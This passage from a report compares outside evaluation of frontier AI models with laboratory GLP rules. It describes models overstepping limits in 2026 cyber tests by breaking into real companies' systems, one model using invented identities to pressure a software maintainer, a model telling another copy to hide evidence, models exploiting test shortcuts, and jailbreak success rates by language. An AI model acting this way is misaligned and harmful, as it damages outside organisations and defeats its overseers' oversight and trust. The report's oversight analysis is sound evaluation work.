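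The Astra card reports that Apollo had three days, so readers can give the result less weight. It does not include how much time Apollo wanted, who set the limit or whether OpenAI paid Apollo.

### Irregular's cyber tests

Irregular, a security company, tested whether Astra could attack computer systems. It ran three sets of challenges, including one of its own, in closed environments without public internet access. This precaution has failed in some other cyber evaluations. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of the flaws were previously unknown and affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

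Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place. Astra also failed all seven "Elite" challenges. The summary does not give the time Irregular had or the exact version of the model.

Irregular is disclosing the flaws to those responsible for the affected software. It therefore has duties to outsiders that a toxicology laboratory rarely has, because a toxicology laboratory's studies do not normally uncover defects in other companies' products.

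### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, has described how its members use outside assessors and distinguishes three functions that the assessors serve.

**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun a test, review whether the method measures what it should, or examine the argument from the results to a claim that the model is safe.

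**Robustness** means testing the same claim by a different method that the assessor chooses. The Forum gives METR and Apollo as examples. It also counts adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to get past a model's safeguards, as robustness.

**Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer then uses internally.

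Supplementation is the closest to contract research. The Forum wants it to have "well-defined scopes of work", as a contract with a CRO would. But a CRO's study director signs a report and is responsible for the validity of the data, whereas the biosecurity specialist hands over a test and may never see the results. The specialist is therefore more like a consultant to the sponsor.

Confirming a developer's results resembles a sponsor's audit of its contract laboratory, except that the outside evaluator audits the sponsor. The roles are reversed because AI developers, as sponsors, produce most of their own data.

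In 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had argued in the report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Outside evaluators can evidently publish an unwelcome finding about a company that cooperates with them.

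METR also published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original because it covers the report as METR first received it. METR (2026) had already published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one for the 11 February text and one for the 3 March text. In both cases an appendix sets out the differences, so a reader can follow the revisions almost as well as in an amended GLP report.

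An earlier case shows why a developer may prefer confirmation. When OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, a model anyone could download, it wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could run such an experiment, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure as a result, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the rest. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary in October 2025. The reviewers depended on evidence from OpenAI, but they could at least compare its public account with their own.

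Robustness has no good counterpart in GLP. Regulators accept each other's toxicity data partly because laboratories follow the same Test Guidelines, so a new method would be a drawback. The Forum argues that using different methods is a strength because agreement between them increases confidence, but it concedes that the lack of technical standards makes the results hard to compare. Both points are reasonable. When no one yet knows which test is best, there is good reason to try several, but regulators then cannot compare the results as if they came from the same test.

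### The Codex baseline

An AI model needs a harness to do more than answer questions. The harness gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry when something fails. The same model can therefore fail a task in one harness and complete it in another.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends choosing the harness according to the claim. Evaluators should use the strongest credible setup to find the most a model can do, and the same setup for every model, or a fixed set of standard ones, to compare models. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, which it calls a "common floor", and gives them specific guidance on getting the best performance.

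The argument for this request is that a weak harness produces false reassurance. In OpenAI's simulated cyber attacks, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant parts during a long task. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model's performance. Performance also depends on the amount of computing. When AISI raised the budget in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising.

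Anyone who plans to misuse a model can use Codex, so a test that leaves it out may underestimate the danger. The equivalent mistake in toxicology would be to give rats too little of a weedkiller and then report that it is harmless. A minimum standard for tools also prevents a developer from quietly benefiting from an evaluator's poor ones. Codex is open-source, so an evaluator can inspect what it does.

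The argument against this practice is that the company under test provides part of the method. Even if its guidance is excellent, an evaluator who relies on it may stop looking for techniques that OpenAI has not thought of. If five evaluators all use Codex, a flaw in Codex affects all five baselines, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An evaluator with three days must also spend some of that time on a run the developer requested.

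A harness that suits one company's models can distort comparisons with other companies' models. METR uses a small set of standard harnesses for all the models in a batch. When it changed its tasks and software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup. OpenAI's playbook calls this an appropriate way to make comparisons, and the request for a Codex baseline does not rule it out.

Developers also gain from high scores, because customers want capable models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised scores of 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 test and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A harness that draws out a model's best performance can therefore help the company's marketing as well as a safety evaluator. To compare scores from different companies, readers need to know which harness produced each one.

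OpenAI's request seems reasonable as long as evaluators use Codex in addition to their own harness. They can then publish both results, and a large gap between the two would be useful to readers. It would be less reasonable to ask evaluators to use Codex alone. GLP has a comparable minimum in the Test Guidelines, but governments set those jointly, and no sponsor can revise them between studies.

The playbook does not settle how to choose a harness for tests of misbehaviour. This is a significant gap because METR believes the prompts in a harness can affect how often a model cheats.

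OpenAI also wants reports to describe the claim under test, the model's version and settings, the budget, the harness and the checks for distorted results. These items make up much of a GLP study plan, but a study plan is written before the experiment starts, while the playbook covers what evaluators should report afterwards. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, shows why the timing matters. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after excluding successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the test. METR normally applies this rule, so there is no reason to suspect the result. An evaluator without such a rule could decide whether to count those successes after seeing both estimates.

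### GLP duties and safeguards compared

The first duty that the OECD gives a sponsor is to help the laboratory verify the identity of the test item. A laboratory running a rat study can also analyse the powder it receives, but an evaluator who reaches an AI model over the internet usually has to trust the developer's statement of which version it is. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative" version of Astra. The developer judged it representative, and nobody outside could repeat the comparison without access to both that version and the final one.

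Developers do better at warning evaluators about known problems. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol had misbehaved internally, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A sponsor that warns a laboratory about a toxic substance does much the same, but to protect the staff, whereas METR used OpenAI's information as evidence about the model.

The largest difference is in how the draft report is handled. Under OECD Document No. 21, a sponsor may comment, the laboratory keeps the correspondence or the drafts, and the study director can issue the report even if the sponsor never answers. Under the Supplier contract, the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval. The excerpts set no deadline for that approval and do not require anyone to keep the drafts, though an evaluator may do so.

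Even a complete file would be of little use without someone like a GLP inspector, whom no contract can keep out. OpenAI's contract excerpts make no exception for inspectors, but one of them permits disclosures required by law or a court. A government could therefore give inspectors access by passing a law, without waiting for developers to rewrite their contracts.

OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", which presumably keeps their test questions out of the training of later models. It also means that nobody could reconstruct the experiment from OpenAI's side, so the evaluator's records may be the only ones. GLP would require the evaluator to archive its raw data, but OpenAI's published terms do not mention an archive.

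GLP laboratories depend on sponsors for money, and even an AI evaluator that refuses money depends on the developer for access. METR's list of its model evaluations has fifteen entries, twelve of them marked as partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download, so METR can test them without permission. It cannot test an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model unless the company agrees. A critical evaluator might therefore fear losing its access. The review of Anthropic's report suggests that this fear does not always keep METR from criticizing a developer. In September 2026, four months after publishing that review, METR reported on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, again as a partner.

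Developers may also leave an evaluation out of a system card, as GLP sponsors may leave out a study. If AI developers had to give advance notice of evaluations, as the European Union requires for pesticide studies, the public could see whether one was missing.

### Who did what in the GPT-6 Astra card

The Astra card is a good test of how far the GLP roles fit, because so many organisations contributed to it.

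| Contributor | Contribution | Closest GLP role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Built Astra, ran most of the tests, wrote the card and decided on the release | Sponsor and test facility |
| Apollo Research | Tested for deception and sabotage | Laboratory with its own study |
| Irregular | Ran cyber attack challenges | CRO with its own study |
| SecureBio | Tested knowledge of biology and the safeguards against misuse; wrote virology questions that OpenAI used | Laboratory with its own study; also supplier of a method |
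| AISI | Tested alignment, and whether monitors could follow the model's reasoning | None; a government laboratory that cannot refuse the product |
| Gray Swan | Ran 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in other content | Specialist test site |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Searched for ways around the safeguards | Test sites |
| Gryphon Scientific, Dyno Therapeutics, Velocity Bio and an academic collaborator | Supplied questions, data or a test that OpenAI ran | Suppliers |
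| Fourteen outside experts | Answered a survey that helped OpenAI set thresholds for new biology tests | Consultants to the sponsor |
| Safety Advisory Group | Advised OpenAI's leadership on the safeguards | The sponsor's internal review |

Some of these matches are loose. The card does not name the four red-teaming firms in its account of their work, whereas a GLP report must identify its test sites. The card also has no equivalent of a QA statement, in which someone outside the study lists the inspections and their dates.

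The red-teaming firms are probably the closest to GLP test sites, because they worked to the sponsor's criteria. OpenAI rated a jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) by how much forbidden help it unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. It reported that the firms had found none that met the criteria, which leaves out how many lesser ones they found. A sponsor's toxicologist who decides which changes in a rat's liver count as harmful influences the result in a similar way.

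SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, wrote 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, which OpenAI put to Astra in its own testing. SecureBio also ran its Virology Capabilities Test, which appears to be the same set. In OpenAI's run, Astra scored 55.78 per cent, or 63.11 per cent if every refusal counted as a correct answer. SecureBio excluded refused questions and got 57.8 per cent. By that rule, OpenAI's run would come to about 60 per cent. The remaining gap is small and could have several causes, such as a different version of the model.

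All these figures are far above the 22.1 per cent that human virologists averaged, so the choice of how to count refusals did not affect the comparison. It could change the conclusion if a result were close to a threshold. In a GLP study, the study plan would have set one rule for refusals before testing began.

### A package that the sponsor assembles

No single study plan, study director or final report covers all the work in the Astra card. Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and AISI each applied their own methods under different conditions. For example, Apollo had a near-final version, while SecureBio tested both a helpful-only version and versions with safeguards.

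The card is therefore a package of studies, like the set of reports a pesticide maker submits to a regulator. OpenAI was entitled to assemble it as the sponsor, but a GLP package contains the unaltered final reports, while the Astra card contains OpenAI's summaries of the outside work. A reader who has only the card cannot check what a summary left out. Evaluators may publish their own accounts with OpenAI's approval, as METR, Apollo and Irregular have done for earlier models.

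OpenAI did include unwelcome findings in the card. AISI placed Astra in simulated cyber exercises that accidentally appeared to allow internet access. In some runs, the model attacked suppliers of open-source software unrelated to its task, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The card also includes AISI's statement that it could not complete all its planned work on monitoring.

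In the card, nobody independent of OpenAI weighs the findings against each other. OpenAI had planted tempting targets near some very difficult hacking tasks, and Astra never attacked them, while Sol attacked them in 55.4 per cent of runs. OpenAI listed better alignment among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra stays within the limits of a task, and they got different results. The difference may be due to the wording of the instructions, or to Astra recognising AISI's simulation, which AISI was still investigating. The card's section on alignment reports both results but does not reconcile them.

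The sponsor's interpretation is sometimes more severe than the outside evaluator's. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach the Critical level for cyber risk by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Irregular had not seen Astra defeat a fully hardened target, so a summary of its work alone would have made the model seem less dangerous. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra do so. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, though that build lacked some of the usual protections, and needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. It also defeated a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, which obliged the company to add safeguards.

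OpenAI can also change the card after publication, and it had logged several updates by the end of September. On 9 September it removed a chart to reduce confusion, and on 22 September it replaced Astra's results on a health test because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The change log is useful, but unlike an amendment to a GLP report, it does not show the old results.

### The missing study director

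Several people or groups at OpenAI do part of a study director's job. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch. These are decisions about the product, which under GLP are made by the sponsor and then the regulator. The system card names no one who accepts responsibility for the validity of all its data.

None of the outside evaluators could fill the position either. METR's list has no entry for Astra, and it expressly declined a similar role for Sol when it warned readers not to rely on METR for oversight. Apollo could answer only for its six environments, and AISI only for its simulations. Neither could order OpenAI to rerun a test or to supply the same version of the model to everyone, as a study director could order a test site to do.

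One remedy would be to run all the tests as a single multi-site study. A director would decide in advance which model version and harness to use and how to treat refusals, and would have to explain in the final report why AISI's result differed from OpenAI's. This would suit the red-teaming firms and Gray Swan, but it would suit Apollo and METR poorly because they are valuable for choosing their own methods. If the director worked for OpenAI, the sponsor would also have more control than it has now.

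GLP requires a director for each study but not for the whole package, and a regulator reads the reports together. Developers could copy this part fairly easily. Each evaluator would name one person to sign for its work, state which version of the model it tested and for how long, and list what it could not check. OpenAI would attach the signed reports to the card and cut only what is confidential. It would also have to give up its right to withhold approval for any other reason, or it would still decide which signed reports the public could read.

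## Cyber evaluations that reached real organisations

Signed reports would make evaluators accountable for their findings, but an evaluation can also do harm while it is running. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google that should have attacked only practice targets broke into the systems of real companies. The models were running in test environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. In a separate case at AISI, the British government's institute, models tried to deceive real people.

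These tests were "capture the flag" exercises. The tester hides secret information, the flag, in a simulated network belonging to a fictional company and tells the model to break in and find it. Testers often switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with cyber attacks, to measure everything the model can do. The test environment therefore has to keep the model from reaching other people's computers.

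### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In four of these runs the model attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

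In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

All three incidents took place in Irregular's environment. Irregular had chosen the fictional company names, and Anthropic's prompt stated that the model had no internet access. The environment did have internet access, which Anthropic attributed to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic did not explain what each side had misunderstood or which of them should have closed the connection.

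The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have exposed the problem sooner. It later admitted, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

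Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it could reach only two of the three. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was generous to Irregular, but it applied to the fixes and did not settle who was at fault.

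Anthropic's count was also wrong. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's outside review, Anthropic staff found a set that the first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed this in September and confirmed that the same partner had built the environment. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

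Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models' written reasoning described the real targets as part of a simulation. In September, it conceded that it should not have based such strong claims on what the models wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

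### Irregular's explanation

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in mid-August. The company confirmed that its engineers had built the environment and picked the fictional name that matched a real website. They normally check for such overlaps, but missed this one through what it called "human oversight".

Irregular said its typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations and has to be finished in 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of permitted attacks, which ordinary security software also flags.

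This explains why nobody found the attacks quickly, but not why nobody found the open connection, which was there from the start of each run. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing" (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*).

Irregular did not say when the incidents happened or how many there were. It described them as one underlying issue from a single scenario, whereas Anthropic had reported a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. The distinction matters because each company whose systems the models entered needs to know what happened to it.

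### What the other developers disclosed

Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August. One of its models had entered a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site.

Meta confirmed its case in early August, after Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Her sources said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. In a statement reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said it was investigating. No other developer blamed the contractor as directly.

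Google's case became public last, although the tests took place in May. On 18 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The model had guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found online in the others. Google told Hindustan Times' sources that it had notified authorities, without naming them.

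ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported Google's argument that it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini had stopped by itself each time, but only after entering the companies' systems, so this is a weak reason for silence. Irregular's spokesperson said the company had told all the affected developers in late July. Irregular nevertheless wrote in August that its post followed public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google did not comment until about a month later.

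The statements leave several basic questions open:

| Developer | Date of the tests | How the developer learned of the fault | Who told the affected organisations | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own search, from 23 July | Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular; later also the models' behaviour |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | Irregular, on 29 July | Not specified | A misconfigured test environment |
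| Meta | Not disclosed | Probably Irregular, in late July | Not disclosed | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | May | Probably Irregular, in late July | Google says it ensured that they knew | Unintended internet access during Irregular's test |

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, gave the company's account of the notification in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. She also said that the testing partner had changed its procedures.

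Four developers used the same contractor, but only Anthropic reported finding the problem through its own search, which it began because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September to ask whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He had asked the company these questions in August and considered its reply insufficient.

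### The tests at AISI

AISI built and ran its own tests, so it did not share responsibility with a contractor. It deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Developers' filters against cyber attacks were off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran 122 tests of seven models. In 10 of them, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to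 causing it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from the institute's general network monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to inform the users the model had contacted. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August.

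AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It had not told the models what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made it appear to the model that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because some models acted outside the permitted limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

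Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases had different causes but that in each one, the failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. This is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general monitoring worked, but live monitoring of the evaluation could have stopped the model before it contacted anyone.

### Pauses, new conditions and official responses

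Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and announced on 31 August that they had resumed. It also paused its own cyber evaluations briefly, and some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
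- Have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision before the real runs begin.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may and may not attack, as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator must work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. These conditions are sensible, but they give the developer more say over how outsiders test its models, because an evaluator that wants a realistic attack now has to discuss the design with Anthropic. Ending runs early could also lower a model's measured ability, so reports should state how many runs the monitor stopped.

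Live monitoring is probably the most important of these changes. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the transcripts, the ones that block actions during a run reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. Monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Newer models still need containment. In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

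Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed the logs. It promised more manual review, clearer agreements with customers about each test's setup, and a white paper on good practice. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and notification with outside testers. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and now requires an active justification for internet access.

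No regulator appears to have published findings on these incidents. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded to Meta's case by calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. METR is conducting the most substantial outside inquiry under way. In September, Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and permitted employees to share confidential information with it for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. AISI also plans a review by METR.

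### Gaps that GLP would have closed

GLP would have helped most with the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. If a shared study plan had specified a test without internet access, a principal investigator at Irregular would have had to sign it, confirming that the environment met this condition. A careless person might have signed without checking, but everyone would have known who was responsible for checking.

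GLP also requires the test facility's management to approve each site. If staff from any of the four developers had visited Irregular and tried to open a public website from inside the exercise, they would probably have found the open connection within minutes. Site approval concerns the quality of the work rather than the safety of outsiders, but the open connection threatened both, because a model that attacks the wrong company is not taking the test that the developer designed.

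QA staff could have found the problem in the same way, but they would have had little chance of finding it by reading transcripts. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, an inspector who reads 100 transcripts at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. An inspector who checked the equipment could have found the open connection in any run.

GLP would have required a record of any deviation found and an assessment of its effect on the results. The companies concentrated on the security consequences. Anthropic's July post, for example, does not discuss whether the affected runs counted towards any published score.

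A monitoring authority could also have inspected Irregular's records for all its customers, whatever the contracts said about confidentiality, and counted the incidents itself. Government, at least, would then not have depended on a newspaper to learn of Google's.

### Gaps that GLP would have left open

The sponsor's duty to warn a laboratory of known hazards would have helped only partly. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, but it has not said in its accounts of the incidents whether it specifically warned Irregular. It also did not know before the incidents that the problem was so severe. Evaluators test unreleased models partly to discover such hazards, so they should assume that a model may be dangerous even if the developer has reported no hazards.

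AISI's tests could have followed GLP and still gone wrong. The study plan would have recorded the internet access, the study director would have approved the plan, the staff would have followed it, and QA staff could truthfully have reported that they did. GLP might have caught the faulty prompts, which affected the validity of the test, but it does not require anyone to ask whether a properly documented experiment could harm people outside it.

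GLP also does not require anyone to tell those people. It is meant to keep a neighbour's pesticide out of a residue trial, but if the trial's weedkiller drifts onto the neighbour's crops, the neighbour has to rely on other laws. The companies whose systems the models entered were in the same position, and two of them learned of the intrusion only because Anthropic contacted them.

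## Joint model testing by government institutes and rival developers

Organisations can share an evaluation by splitting the work or by repeating it. In the wheat trial, the sites split the work: field stations grew the crop and one laboratory measured the residues. If the study director had also sent half of each frozen sample to a second laboratory and compared the two sets of figures, the laboratories would have repeated the measurement. Chemists call this an interlaboratory comparison or a ring test.

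Splitting a study between sites brings in skills or locations that one organisation lacks, but it does not show whether another laboratory would have measured the same amount of residue. Repeating the study at another laboratory shows how much the result depends on who obtained it. GLP's multi-site rules cover split studies and do not require a second site to repeat any of the work.

### The British and American tests of 2024

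In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Claude test among the first real signs of collaboration between such institutes.

The two institutes published joint reports, but each ran its own tests in areas such as biology, cyber attacks and software development. On the American institute's cyber challenges, o1 did better than the best older model in the comparison, while on the British institute's it did worse. Both results may be right, since the challenges were different, but readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from the challenges and how much from the way each institute ran the model. In GLP terms, these were two separate studies of the same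 test item in one report.

### Ten languages, two models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The institutes tested a model from Meta's Llama family that anyone can download, measuring its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages.

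Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The full set had 699 prompts, but some languages had only part of it.

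The institutes mostly split the work. Japan translated one of the three sets of prompts into the other languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and sent the answers out with a marking guide. Kenya then marked the Kiswahili answers, South Korea the Korean ones, and Canada the Cantonese and Telugu ones, among others. A third language model also marked the answers as a judge, so that the institutes could compare its marks with those people gave.

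Human markers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's to be acceptable. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent.

The judge and the people disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of answers), Telugu (15.0) and Mandarin (10.6). These rates understate how often the judge missed unacceptable answers. Japan's team examined 400 of one model's answers, and the judge missed 40 of the 81 that people had marked as unacceptable. For the other model it missed 19 of 30. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so its errors all made the models look safer, and running more prompts would not have corrected this.

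The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) and mentions the large gaps in Japanese and Telugu.

Human marking also had problems. When a prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, the model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French marker found enough detail to act on. Another prompt, which tested copyright, made no sense under Canadian law because T. S. Eliot's work has been out of copyright there since 2016. The markers could also see which model had written an answer and how the judge had marked it. Japan's team recommended hiding both in future.

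Japan also repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, using the same settings as Singapore but a slightly different inference environment (the software and hardware that run the model). In Japan's run, attempts to make one model ignore its instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. For the other model, the rates were 33 and 23 per cent.

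By that count, the weaker model resisted about 36 per cent of the Japanese attacks, while Singapore's run gave it an acceptability rate of about 50 per cent in Japanese. The different environment could explain the gap, but so could the marking, which was automatic for Japan's figure and done by people for Singapore's. The gap could also be partly chance, since most of the published results rest on a single run. A ring test would have kept the marking the same, so that any remaining difference came from the laboratory.

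### Agents that handle other people's data

The third exercise, published on 17 July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. All ten members of the network except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, call it the largest the members had run. The exercise had one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyber attacks.

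Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks. The institutes tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. In one task, the agent had to post some tweets from a file, and one tweet in the file contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user what to do.

The institutes again split the work. They translated the tasks and the code of the simulated tools, Singapore ran the tests, and the institutes divided the marking by language. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English results. The marking sheets no longer showed the judges' verdicts, which corrected a fault in the second exercise.

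The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one 23 per cent. One judge model disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Because these rates vary so much, a judge that did well in one language cannot safely replace people in another.

Some passes were misleading. The smaller model leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team concluded from the transcripts that the model was less able to follow a malicious instruction in Farsi and often failed to operate the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

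South Korea separately tested the larger model at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, where a higher temperature makes a model's output more random. It ran each setting five times and found no significant effect on safety. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judge. These experiments were useful, but each institute changed something different, so none of them checked another institute's result.

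The chapters on individual languages also report different English pass rates for the larger model. Canada's chapter on Farsi gives 57.1 per cent, and France's chapter on French gives 60 per cent. The two teams may have treated unclear cases differently. A study director would have had to choose one figure or explain why they differed.

Two of the participants, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026), then jointly evaluated how agents leak data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them. They chose the subject because agents in the third exercise had struggled with it.

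### Hacking tasks with one setting changed at a time

AISI led the cyber strand and ran the tests with Australia and the European Union's AI Office. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The institutes tested two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, with 79 easier ones.

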